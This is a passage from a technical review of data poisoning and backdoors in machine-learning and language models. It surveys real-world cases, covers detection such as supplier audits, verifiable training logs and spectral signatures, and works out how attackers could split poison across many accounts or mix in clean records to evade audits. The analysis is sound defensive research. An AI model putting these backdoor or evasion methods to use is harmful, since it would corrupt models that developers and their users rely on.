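Moving records between batches did more damage. For the image models, the last column shows their best accuracy at any point, which they reached during the first pass, before the attack began. After it began, they did little better than guessing.

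### Backdoors from unaltered records

Shumailov and colleagues also used genuine images to plant a backdoor. At each step, the attacker works out the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would produce, then looks for genuine images X that produce nearly the same one:

minimise ‖g(poisoned batch) − g(X)‖.

The training step depends on the batch's combined gradient, so the model learns much as it would from the poisoned images. Random sampling was enough to find suitable batches. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 91% of the time for a white-box attacker and 68% for a black-box one, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned images. The first two results varied widely, with margins of 13 and 19 points. The attacker needs more control than for reordering alone, because the attack repeats some records and may leave others out.

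These older results on small classifiers do not establish that the attack would work on a large language model. The black-box attacker needs a first pass to collect and rank the data, but language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only once. An attacker might instead rearrange records within a large storage buffer, or target fine-tuning, where several passes are more common. The attacks also needed a high enough learning rate, which is consistent with the η² term. Shumailov and colleagues argue that attackers have more opportunities with large models, since different people or companies may control the many components that store and deliver the data.

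### Access required and visible evidence

The attacks require different access, but inspecting records one at a time would rarely expose any of them.

| Attack | Access required | What an inspector of single records would see |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier raises own value scores | A way to submit records, plus queries to the previous model or knowledge of the data and training method | Real records with slight changes and correct labels |
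| Insider distorts value scores | Control of the scoring model's training | Unaltered records |
| Slanted choice of accurate records | Control of selection | Accurate records, some openly favouring one side |
| Logit-linear selection | Control of selection, plus any suitable model that gives answer probabilities | Ordinary preference pairs that do not mention the target |
| Reordering | Control of the software or storage that delivers batches | Unaltered records |

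Reading the whole selected set would probably reveal a slanted choice of articles, but it is less reliable for detecting hidden preferences. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers complete datasets and asked them to predict a side effect. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. These figures cover all four of the team's methods, so the rates for logit-linear selection alone could differ.

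Reordering leaves no evidence in the dataset. Every record is genuine, the selected set is the one the developer approved, and a cryptographic hash of the files would match. To detect the attack, a developer would have to compare a trustworthy log of the batches that reached the model with the order that the shuffling program should have produced.

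## Attempts outside the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly trained the poisoned models themselves, so they knew which records were poisoned and could compare the result with a clean model. Outsiders studying a commercial system usually don't know what data the developer used or how the model would have behaved without the poison.

A report that someone has "poisoned" such a system can therefore contain up to three claims: that someone planted the material, that a developer collected it for training, and that it changed the trained model. The table shows how much published evidence supports each claim in the best-known cases.

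| Case | Planted | Collected for training | Changed a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "not spam" reports to Gmail, 2017–18 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pro-Kremlin Pravda websites | Yes | Asserted, without direct evidence | Disputed |
| Fake local news sites in the US, 2026 | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Uptake unknown | No evidence | No evidence |
| Websites that trap crawlers in endless pages | Yes | One page found in a public dataset | No evidence |
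| Reddit group r/poison, 2026 | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |

### Training data and search results

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and write the answer from the pages they find. Poisoning the search results can therefore put a false claim into an answer without changing the model's parameters. This can work within hours, and it stops working when the false page disappears or the search engine no longer returns it. What a model learns in training can affect its answers even with search turned off, and remains until the developer retrains the model.

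People often confuse poisoning a model's training data with planting false information on web pages that chatbots find by searching. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship and ranked himself first. Leading chatbots were repeating the story less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, because 24 hours is far too short for a developer to collect it, train a model on it and release the result.

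Timing can help show whether an assistant's false answer came from its training data or from a web search, and so can asking the same question with search turned off. Neither method can show that a particular page taught the model a falsehood, since the model could have learned it from another page. Some assistants also keep notes about each user between conversations. Planting false entries in those notes, which Microsoft calls "memory poisoning", also leaves the model itself unchanged.

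### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports that a message is spam or "not spam". These reports work as labels, so a spammer with enough accounts can poison the training data by submitting false ones.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that Google regularly saw the most advanced spam groups reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. At least four large attempts took place between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so this first-hand account is good evidence that people planted false labels in a working system.

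The account describes the episodes as attempts, without specifying how many of the false reports Google trained on or whether the filter shifted. Google could have measured any shift by running each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before release, as Bursztein recommends. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one classifier might not have changed which messages reached an inbox.

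### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. It put out more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, which it called "LLM grooming" (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

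In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Its researchers wrote that the network's articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", as the AI Incident Database records. In *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the Alliance for Securing Democracy stated as fact that the articles also enter the training data of major chatbots. NewsGuard's test could not establish this because it covered only the chatbots' answers, and several of the chatbots could search the web and may have found the articles there.

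People use the word "grooming" for both routes, which adds to the confusion. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) applies it to attempts to exploit *data voids*, topics for which a search returns few results from legitimate sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested whether data voids could explain the results. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

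Fourteen of the 34 citations of Pravda sites came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts. The other 20 came from prompts written to match obscure stories found only on Pravda sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda when they could find little else.

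This explains the citations well, but citations are a weak test of whether training contributed. They show what a chatbot found by searching, and a model that had learned a falsehood in training could repeat it without citing anything. The published rates imply that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini's false answers could have come from training, from search results it didn't cite, or from ordinary error, and the study does not distinguish between these.

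The study gives good reason to doubt the 33% figure but does not settle how the remaining falsehoods got into the answers. A later retest published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) also found no Pravda sources, though its author calls it anecdotal. All these tests used chatbots that companies have since replaced.

Even proof that a model had learned one of the claims in training would not show that the claim came from Pravda, because the network copies Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Lawfare also points out that some false stories spread so widely through fringe websites that AI systems pick them up without anyone deliberately targeting those systems.

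### Fake local news before an election

In October 2026, *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a network of fake local news sites covering at least 14 US states. VisionHeight, an Israeli security company, had found 460 pages, many of which repeated that a named candidate was the stronger choice on housing, taxes or some other issue. The sites explicitly allowed the crawlers of major American AI companies and cited one another to look credible. VisionHeight did not say who was behind them.

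The company confirmed that Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, had cited one of the pages as its first source, which is evidence of search poisoning. Poisoning training data would be of little use to an operation aimed at a November election, because the data might not affect a released model until months after the vote. Developers may still have collected the pages for later models, but nobody has shown that they did.

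### Poison Fountain and other protests

*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026 that asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links collect computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, its anonymous organisers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told reporters that the organisers work for major US AI companies.

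The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that Anthropic's October 2025 paper inspired Poison Fountain by showing that a few malicious documents could degrade a model. But the 250 documents in that experiment made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general. A few hundred faulty programs among millions of ordinary ones would probably not do that.

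Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would join or whether AI companies could easily filter out the data. Filtering may be difficult, since the code filter that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested let through most of the deliberately faulty programs they tried. But that test did not measure how many such files crawlers have collected or how the files affected a model.

Other site owners use *tarpits*, which trap crawlers in an endless supply of generated pages. Their complaint is often the narrower one that crawlers ignore the file in which a website states what they may visit. The developer of one tarpit, Nepenthes, said in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* that fighting back was worthwhile "even if it's not successful". Nobody knows how many sites run it, partly because its users are discouraged from saying so. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues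 found a page from a site of this kind in FineWeb, which is direct evidence that a crawler collected it, but a single page is very unlikely to have affected any model trained on the dataset.

Artists have used software that subtly alters their pictures before they post them, so that a model trained on the pictures learns the wrong thing. They target the crawlers that collect training data, usually to stop companies copying their work rather than to disable AI.

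The Reddit group r/poison began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). In its best-known success, members posted an absurd story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, and the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo for a time repeated the claim when people asked about it. The summary now appears to have been corrected.

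A search summary that changes within weeks, in both directions, fits live search much better than training, although AdNews describes DuckDuckGo's model as having "absorbed" the story. The group could still affect training data, since Reddit posts are valuable to developers and the Olmo team used them at several stages. But Olmo's web snapshots ended in 2024, before the group existed, and no developer has reported finding the group's posts in a newer training set. A Reddit spokesperson, who called the group r/poisonai, told AdNews that Reddit had taken no action against it because the content was clearly satire.

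### Motives and harm to bystanders

Spammers want their messages delivered, and the people behind the election sites apparently want votes. The protesters' aims vary more. In a discussion titled *Poison Fountain* on the forum Hacker News, one commenter thought the project was meant to make AI companies pay for data. Another replied that its statement reads as opposition to AI itself. The project's anonymous source argued that regulation could no longer stop a technology that had already spread worldwide, leaving only weapons.

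The main objection is that the poisoner cannot choose who gets hurt. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". If buggy code did degrade a coding assistant, it would harm programmers who relied on the assistant and customers who used their software. Small developers and universities might suffer more than the intended targets, because they depend more on public datasets and have less money for filtering.

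This objection matters only if the attack works, because filters that remove the poison protect bystanders as well as AI companies. Search poisoning is different because it immediately misleads whoever reads the answer and does no lasting damage to the model.

Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, cites an article on whether data poisoning is a new form of civil disobedience, but doubts that poisoning counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online. There is also no sharp line between protest and marketing. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies do much the same thing when they write web pages to influence what chatbots say about their brands.

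### Microsoft's reports on coding agents

Microsoft published two pieces of research in November 2026 that could be mistaken for reports of real attacks. One, the post *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can make coding agents run malicious commands. Microsoft's summary of the post does not mention any real attacks that used such files.

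*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper by an overlapping team, is a demonstration. The team fine-tuned two open models on poisoned examples, then used reinforcement learning to restore the coding ability the models had lost. The backdoor worked up to 96.2% of the time, and some poisoned models did better than the clean ones on standard tests, which would encourage people to download them. The attacker in this scenario controls all the fine-tuning and publishes the finished model, so the poisoned examples never have to get past another developer's data selection.

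The other technique, called Lazarus, plants a backdoor by editing about ten neurons in a finished model. It involves no training data, so it is model poisoning rather than data poisoning. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use it.

### Why the lack of a confirmed case proves little

To confirm that planted material changed a commercial model, an investigator would need to find it in the training data and then show that the model behaves differently because of it. The best test is to train a second model without the material, but this is expensive and usually only the developer can do it. Developers also have a reason not to publicize a successful attack. Syros and colleagues note that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded model has no backdoor.

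The lack of reported attacks could equally mean that attacks rarely work. HalfLife estimates that very few planted comments reach a training set, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign of real attacks through expired domains.

A small calculation shows how little the silence tells us about a single attack. Let p be the probability someone gives to n successful attacks having happened, with none as the only alternative, and let d be the chance that outsiders would have confirmed any one of them. If they have confirmed none, the probability becomes

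p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p].

Suppose, for illustration, that each successful attack has an independent 10% chance of coming to light. Someone who thought it 50% likely that there had been one successful attack rather than none should lower that estimate only to about 47% if no case has been confirmed. For 20 successful attacks rather than none, the estimate should fall from 50% to about 11%. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore better evidence against frequent success than against rare success.

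d also depends on the payload. A developer would probably notice an attack that made a model worse at everything, as Poison Fountain intends, although the public might not learn the cause. A slight bias towards one company, or a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered, could go unnoticed for the life of the model.

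## Detecting suspicious selection patterns

A supplier who tailors records to a selector can make each record look acceptable, but the selector will then keep an unusually large share of that supplier's records. A developer can look for this pattern without knowing what the payload is, but needs a log of every record in the pool, including the ones the selector rejected.

### What the pipeline has to log

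Ren and colleagues point out that developers already document where their data came from, for licensing and accountability. To audit how that data was selected, a developer also has to log what happened to each record and why.

| Log entry | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the record's content | Check later that nobody has altered or replaced the record |
| Source, including the supplier's account and the delivery | Count how many records each supplier submitted |
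| Score, with the selector's version | Rerun the selection, or compare it with another selector's |
| Cutoff at the time | See how narrowly a record passed, and notice if someone moved the threshold |
| Outcome, with the reason for any exemption | Count how many of each supplier's records survived |

If the log lists only the selected records, it might show that 150 of a supplier's records are in the training set, but not whether the supplier submitted 500 or 5,000. With a budget that selects 15% of all submitted records, selecting 150 of 500 (30%) would be suspicious, while 150 of 5,000 (3%) would be far below average.

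The recorded source of a document can also be misleading. Olmo's pipeline keeps the latest copy of a duplicated page, which may come from a different address than the original. A planted comment appears on someone else's website, so a log that records only the web address will point to the site's owner rather than the commenter.

Auditors also need to keep records of the audit itself. Ren and colleagues published summary results from their supplier audit and hashes for the files in their release. But they did not keep the audit's original configuration or the file of simulated draws, so nobody can repeat the audit exactly.

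### Testing one supplier

The audit that Ren and colleagues propose is one part of a defence called CONCERT. Its null hypothesis is that a supplier's identity has nothing to do with which records the selector keeps. Selection would then work like a raffle in which N records enter, k of them win, and the supplier holds n tickets. The supplier's number of wins, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution:

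P(X = x) = C(n, x) × C(N − n, k − x) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected number of wins is nk/N, and the standard deviation is

√[n × (k/N) × (1 − k/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1)].

The p-value is the probability that luck alone would give the supplier at least as many wins as it got. A very small p-value means that luck is a poor explanation.

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 records, 500 of them from one supplier, and the selector keeps 1,500. By chance, it would keep about 75 of that supplier's records. If it keeps 150, the excess is clearly suspicious. Now suppose an attacker submits the same 500 records through ten accounts, and the selector again keeps 150, with 15 from each account.

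| | One supplier | Each of ten suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Records submitted | 500 | 50 |
| Expected number selected | 75 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Actual number selected | 150 | 15 |
| Standard deviations above expected | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| p-value | Below one in a million billion | 0.0052 |

The selector keeps the attacker's records at twice the usual rate in both cases, but chance can more easily explain the doubled rate when the supplier is smaller. If a supplier has a tenth as many records, the number kept beyond what is expected also falls to a tenth, while the standard deviation falls only to about a third.

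A p-value of 0.0052 would still be fairly convincing if the developer had tested only one supplier. But if every supplier in this pool submitted 50 records, there are 200 suppliers to test, and about one would reach 15 by luck even if all of them were honest.

### Correcting for many suppliers

Two standard corrections deal with this problem. Both use an error level α, usually 0.05, and start by sorting the p-values of all m suppliers from smallest to largest.

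The *Holm* correction limits the chance of even one false alarm to α. The developer compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, flagging suppliers until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* correction instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The developer finds the largest j for which the jth smallest p-value is at most jα/m, then flags the j suppliers with the smallest p-values.

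With 200 suppliers, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/200, or 0.00025, so none of the attacker's ten accounts would raise an alarm. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the tenth p-value with 10 × 0.05/200, or 0.0025, and would not flag the accounts either. If each had one more record selected, their p-values would fall to 0.0019 and Benjamini-Hochberg would flag all ten. Under Holm, an account would need 18 selected records to raise the first alarm.

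The ten accounts would rarely get exactly 15 places each. If the 150 places were distributed among them at random, each account would have about a one in five chance of reaching 18, so Holm's method would flag at least one of them about 90% of the time. Fifty accounts with ten records each would be much safer for the attacker. If all suppliers were that small, there would be 1,000 to test, and an account would need eight of its ten records selected to be flagged. The chance of flagging at least one of the fifty would be below 10%.

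Web data is spread this thinly even without an attacker. If the developer treats each of a million domains as a supplier, Holm's first threshold is 0.00000005. At a 15% budget, a domain with fewer than nine pages in the pool can't have a p-value below that, even if the selector keeps every page.

Benjamini-Hochberg also has a weaker guarantee here than usual. Its standard guarantee covers tests that are independent or tend to rise and fall together, but supplier counts tend to move in opposite directions because each place that goes to one supplier is unavailable to the others. For cases like this, Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022) proved a bound in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*. At a nominal level of 5%, the expected share of false alarms could be as high as 31%, however many suppliers there are.

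This bound is a worst case, and Chi and colleagues call it quite conservative. Among 200 suppliers of equal size, the correlation between any two counts is only about −0.005, so the true rate is probably much closer to 5%. Holm's method keeps its guarantee under any dependence, which is why Ren and colleagues use it as their main control.

### How well the audit works

To measure false alarms, Ren and colleagues took a pool that contained poison and kept its scores and selection outcomes fixed. They then shuffled the records among equal-sized suppliers 1,000 times, so that the poison was not concentrated in any one supplier. With the Holm correction, the audit flagged at least one supplier in 2.9% to 5.1% of the shuffles, close to the intended rate. This shows that the test behaves correctly when source and selection are unrelated, but the experiment does not measure how often the audit would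 flag honest suppliers in a real market, where some have better data than others.

The audit reliably catches a single supplier who submits all the poison, but it caught suppliers far less often when Ren and colleagues spread the poison over six of them.

| Payload | Detected under Benjamini-Hochberg | Detected under Holm |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 48.25% | 28.5% |
| Insecure code | 33.83% | 17.25% |

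These figures are probably shares of suppliers rather than of attacks. The experiment had 200 trials for each combination, and three of the four percentages can't come from a whole number of trials out of 200. All four fit a whole number of suppliers out of 1,200, or six per trial. If so, the audit caught at least one of the six more often than the table's percentages, and one confirmed attacker gives the developer a reason to look for the others.

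The six suppliers probably also held ordinary records. In the code pool described earlier, DEITA kept all 93 poisoned records. If those records had been split among six suppliers that held nothing else, each supplier would have had a p-value below one in a trillion, and the audit would almost certainly have detected them.

Mixing in ordinary records lowers a supplier's overall selection rate, and the formula suggests that an attacker could hide completely this way. If a supplier submits 1,000 records and the selector rejects 850, the supplier's selection rate is 15%. That is average when the selector keeps 15% of all records, even if the 150 it selected from this supplier are all poison. A developer could respond by testing each topic or delivery separately, but would then need to run more tests and set a stricter threshold for each. Both the evasion and the response are inferences from the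 arithmetic, not experimental results.

### Why a good supplier raises the same alarm

The null hypothesis is that a supplier is average, so rejecting it doesn't show that the supplier is dishonest. A selector is supposed to favour good data and should keep a higher share of records than average from a publisher of carefully edited textbooks. If it keeps 150 of the publisher's 500 records, the p-value is the same as the attacker's.

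An audit can flag a large supplier for only a small advantage in selection. Suppose a supplier provides 2,000 of the 10,000 records, and the selector keeps 18% of them instead of 15%. That is 360 records instead of the 300 expected by chance, and the p-value is about 0.00002. The audit would flag this supplier but miss ten small accounts whose records were selected at twice the normal rate. A developer should therefore look at each supplier's selection rate as well as its p-value, since the p-value also depends on how much data the supplier sent.

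Ren and colleagues treat flagged suppliers as candidates for a review that takes quality into account, not as proven attackers. One untested way to run such a review would be to have an independent selector rate the records, then repeat the audit among records with similar ratings. The textbook publisher's advantage should mostly disappear, because both selectors rate good writing highly. Records tailored to one selector should still stand out.

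### Finding suppliers who work together

If the developer knew that the attacker's ten accounts belonged together, pooling their records would restore the original, extremely small p-value. The evidence for grouping them must be independent of the selection counts, such as shared payment details, because grouping the most successful accounts afterwards would make chance results look like coordinated manipulation. Among 200 honest suppliers with 50 records each, the luckiest ten would typically have about 127 of their combined 500 records selected, which is nearly seven standard deviations above the expected 75.

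An attacker may be able to keep payment and network details separate, leaving the developer with only the content to examine. The closest evidence on whether content is enough comes from a different problem, the copying of a commercial chatbot by questioning it from many accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, mixed simulated copying campaigns into logs of real conversations. Each campaign used 50 accounts, none of which asked more questions than a typical user.

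Tests that examined one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. Khilar's most robust method summarises the topics of each account's questions, compares them with the previous month's traffic, and looks for a group of accounts that differ from that traffic in the same direction. It ignores how unusual each account is on its own. In 17 weeks of data not used to design the method, it caught every campaign built from a standard set of maths questions. When half of each account's questions were ordinary, it still caught between 50% and 96%, depending on the setup. It raised false alarms in at most about 2% of weeks.

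Several of the method's weaknesses would probably carry over to data suppliers:

- **Honest groups also coordinate.** A team that ran a standard maths test from ten accounts set off the alarm every time. Honest vendors who generate their records with the same language model might look just as coordinated.
- **A patient attacker can shift the baseline.** When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the alarm threshold, detection fell from 98% to 32%. Keeping an old, fixed baseline beside the moving one is Khilar's suggested precaution.
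- **Small groups are hard to find.** The attacker's accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in the main tests. At 2.5% or less, no detector both kept false alarms low and caught many campaigns.

The method worked much better when Khilar identified 30% of a campaign's accounts in advance. It then found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although this test assumed that the monitor knew the campaign's size and had an ideally chosen threshold. This suggests combining the two approaches. The supplier audit might flag one or two accounts, and comparing their content with everyone else's might lead to the rest.

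Khilar also proposes an experiment in which the service restricts a suspicious group at randomly chosen times and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the experiment caught every campaign that moved its work. But in 82% to 98% of runs it also flagged honest teams that had a backup account, so a person would still need to investigate any positive result. A data buyer could similarly pause purchases from one supplier at random and see whether similar records start arriving from another.

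### Checking batches in active learning

In active learning, the developer can check each batch before training on it by comparing the queried records with a random sample of the same size from the pool. The studies of the attacks described earlier did not test these comparisons, so what follows is inferred from how the attacks work.

The developer can apply the hypergeometric test to the source of each record. In the CIFAR-10 test from *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, entropy sampling put about 45 of the 50 poisoned images into its first batch of 100, from a pool of 10,000. If one supplier had provided all 50, a random batch would have contained 0.5 of them on average, and five would have been enough to flag the supplier under Holm's threshold for 200 suppliers.

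Testing every batch can reveal more than testing only the total at the end. The same study attacked a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. With one of the triggers, margin sampling selected 8.2% of the poisoned images in the first round, about eight times the rate expected by chance. Over all ten rounds it selected 13.4%, slightly above the 10% expected from random selection. The first-round figure is only about four images, which would be suspicious but would not pass the Holm threshold.

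Class counts should also expose this attack, because it poisons only one class. With ten equally common classes, a random batch of 100 would have about ten images from each, with a standard deviation of 3. The developer has to wait for the annotators' labels rather than use the model's predictions, because the attack was tested on images that the model misclassifies. An unpoisoned batch can also be unbalanced, since uncertainty sampling favours classes that the model is uncertain about, so it is useful to compare the batch with earlier ones as well.

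For *density* and *near-duplication*, the developer should measure distances between images as the model represents them. The images in Müller and Böttinger's attack would pass an ordinary duplicate check, but in the model's representation they should be far closer to their nearest neighbours than images in a random sample are to theirs. This check would be less useful against the attack in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, because its images are more varied.

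A second model might help there, because that attack did not transfer between models. A developer could train one from a different random start and check whether it also ranks the queried batch highly. The poisoned images should not rank highly in the second model.

Many honest images might also lose their ranks, since models disagree about which ordinary images are uncertain. The check is useful only if honest images keep their ranks noticeably more often than poisoned ones, which would require an experiment on clean batches to find out. The second model should also use a different pretrained network, because images that a shared network can't tell apart will confuse both models.

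### The objection that active learning needs novelty

*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* suggests anomaly detection as a defence but does not test it. The Double-Cross team's objection to filtering out unusual records applies here, because the filter would protect the model by stopping it from learning anything new. The team also considered teaching annotators to recognise the attacker's pattern, but noted that the attacker could keep changing it.

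A developer doesn't have to discard records that a check flags. They could keep the records out of training for a while, or train one model with them and one without and compare the results.

Another reply is that novelty from many sources is less suspicious than novelty from one. If a city introduces a new road sign, several unrelated cameras should soon photograph it, so a developer could wait for a second source before training on such images. But an attacker with several accounts could provide the second source, and waiting can cause harm. In malware detection, the first sample of a new program may come from a single victim, and a detector that waits for confirmation leaves everyone else exposed. The acceptable delay depends on the application, so these replies only partly resolve the conflict.

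### Verifying which data a model used

All of these tests rely on an accurate log. An insider who exempts a favoured supplier from the filters could also edit the log to hide the exemption.

A developer can make later edits to the log detectable by publishing a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the whole log, before training. A common design is the Merkle tree, in which a program hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one code is left. Changing any entry changes the final code. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries, the developer reveals only that entry and about 14 hashes.

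This locks in what the developer wrote down, but doesn't show what the training program used. A *zero-knowledge proof* can connect the two by letting someone prove that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data involved. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, a declared training procedure and a committed dataset. The commitment covers the data's sources, preprocessing and licences, and quotas on how much of each kind of data the training may use.

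The system also proves how the program chose each batch. In its public mode, anyone can replay the sequence, which should expose the reordering attacks described earlier. Another mode hides which records were in each batch but still proves that the program followed the rules.

Generating a proof takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step, while checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. At that rate, proving a small run of 310 steps (three passes through 825 records in batches of eight) would take one and a half to three hours. The system supports only methods that train a small number of added parameters. Pretraining updates every parameter over far more steps, so these figures are not evidence that proving a full pretraining run is practical.

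*ZKPROV* (2025) proves that a developer trained a model on a particular authenticated dataset, but not that every training step was correct. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first commits to the data and the model, then proves that its answers to auditors' later questions are correct. In principle, an auditor could ask for each supplier's selection count and run the hypergeometric test without seeing any records. The commitment would have to cover the rejected records too, since a proof about the selected set alone can't show that someone chose it unfairly. None of these proofs would show that the records are safe, because a developer could also prove that it trained on a poisoned dataset.

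When a developer publishes no such proof, outsiders have to infer the training data from the model's behaviour. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) tests whether a fine-tuned model learned from a particular dataset, using only the model's outputs. Over the range of settings where the test was stable, it detected 95.62% of the datasets that had been used and wrongly flagged 4.38% of those that had not. That is accurate enough to investigate one suspected source, but not to search through many. If an investigator tested 200 datasets and the developer had used only one, the test would produce about nine false alarms and one correct result.

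Tracing individual documents is harder. Akgül and colleagues argue that such tests cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a developer used a particular record, so they favour commitments made in advance. However, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that an auditor can sometimes identify a subset of the training documents while controlling the error rate. For comparison, the auditor needs similar documents that the developer certainly did not use, because differences in topic, date or source can be mistaken for evidence of training.

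The signal was stronger for documents used after pretraining, possibly because models are trained on them more often. A supplier's fine-tuning records may therefore be traceable in a finished model, but a poisoned web page used only once in pretraining would probably leave a signal too weak to detect.

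## Inspecting the records that were selected

An audit of suppliers can suggest whose records to distrust, but it doesn't identify the harmful ones. To find those, a developer has to examine the records or study how a model trained on them responds. The best-known methods come from work on image classifiers between 2017 and 2022. Most look for a small group of records that differs from a clean majority, but a manipulated selector can leave no clean majority.

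### Spectral signatures

A classifier can only act on a trigger if it represents the trigger strongly somewhere in its internal features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned images:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take every record with a given label and save the model's features for it, a list of numbers R(x) from one of the later layers.
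3. Subtract the average of these lists, R̄.
4. Find the direction v along which the lists vary most.
5. Score each record by its squared distance from the average in that direction, τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the highest-scoring records, do the same for every other label, and train a new model from scratch.

The developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned records, and the method removes 1.5 times that many. With a limit of 500, it removes 750 records from each class, and at least 250 of those records are clean if the guess is correct.

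Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images carrying a small mark to one class of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In nine of their sixteen main tests, their method removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the backdoor was essentially gone. The method did worst when the mark was a single pixel, leaving up to 57 of 250 poisoned images. The model had also learned those backdoors less well, which fits the idea that the method detects what the model has learned to rely on. The method did not work when applied to the raw pixels.

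The theory behind the method requires poison to make up less than half of the class. If its share is ε, the poisoned and clean groups are reliably separable when the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. This guarantee requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart at 10% poison and 24.5σ apart at 1%. Detection can succeed with smaller gaps, but rare poison is harder to find and can still be effective. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that always worked with 1% of the data poisoned.

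The method also depends on the model representing poisoned records differently from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images whose features lay close to those of the target class. The test set held 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method was allowed to flag 135. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poison, even though the experimenters had specified which class to search.

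### When poison becomes the majority

Suppose clean records lie at 0 along the direction v and poisoned records lie at 10. The average moves towards 10 as the share of poisoned records grows, which changes the scores.

| Poison's share | Average | Score of a clean record | Score of a poisoned record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 42% | 4.2 | 17.6 | 33.6 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 6 | 36 | 16 |

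When more than 50% of the selected records are poisoned, the method removes clean records first. Selection can raise the poisoned share above that level. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, 9% to 10% of the pool was poisoned. When IFD chose the over-refusal records, the poisoned share rose by a factor of 6.07, which implies that 55% to 61% of the selected set was poisoned.

The problem can be worse within a single class. In the CIFAR-10 attack on active learning described earlier, about 45 of the first 100 queried images were poisoned, all from one class. If the other 55 were spread evenly over ten classes, roughly 90% of the batch's images from that class would be poisoned.

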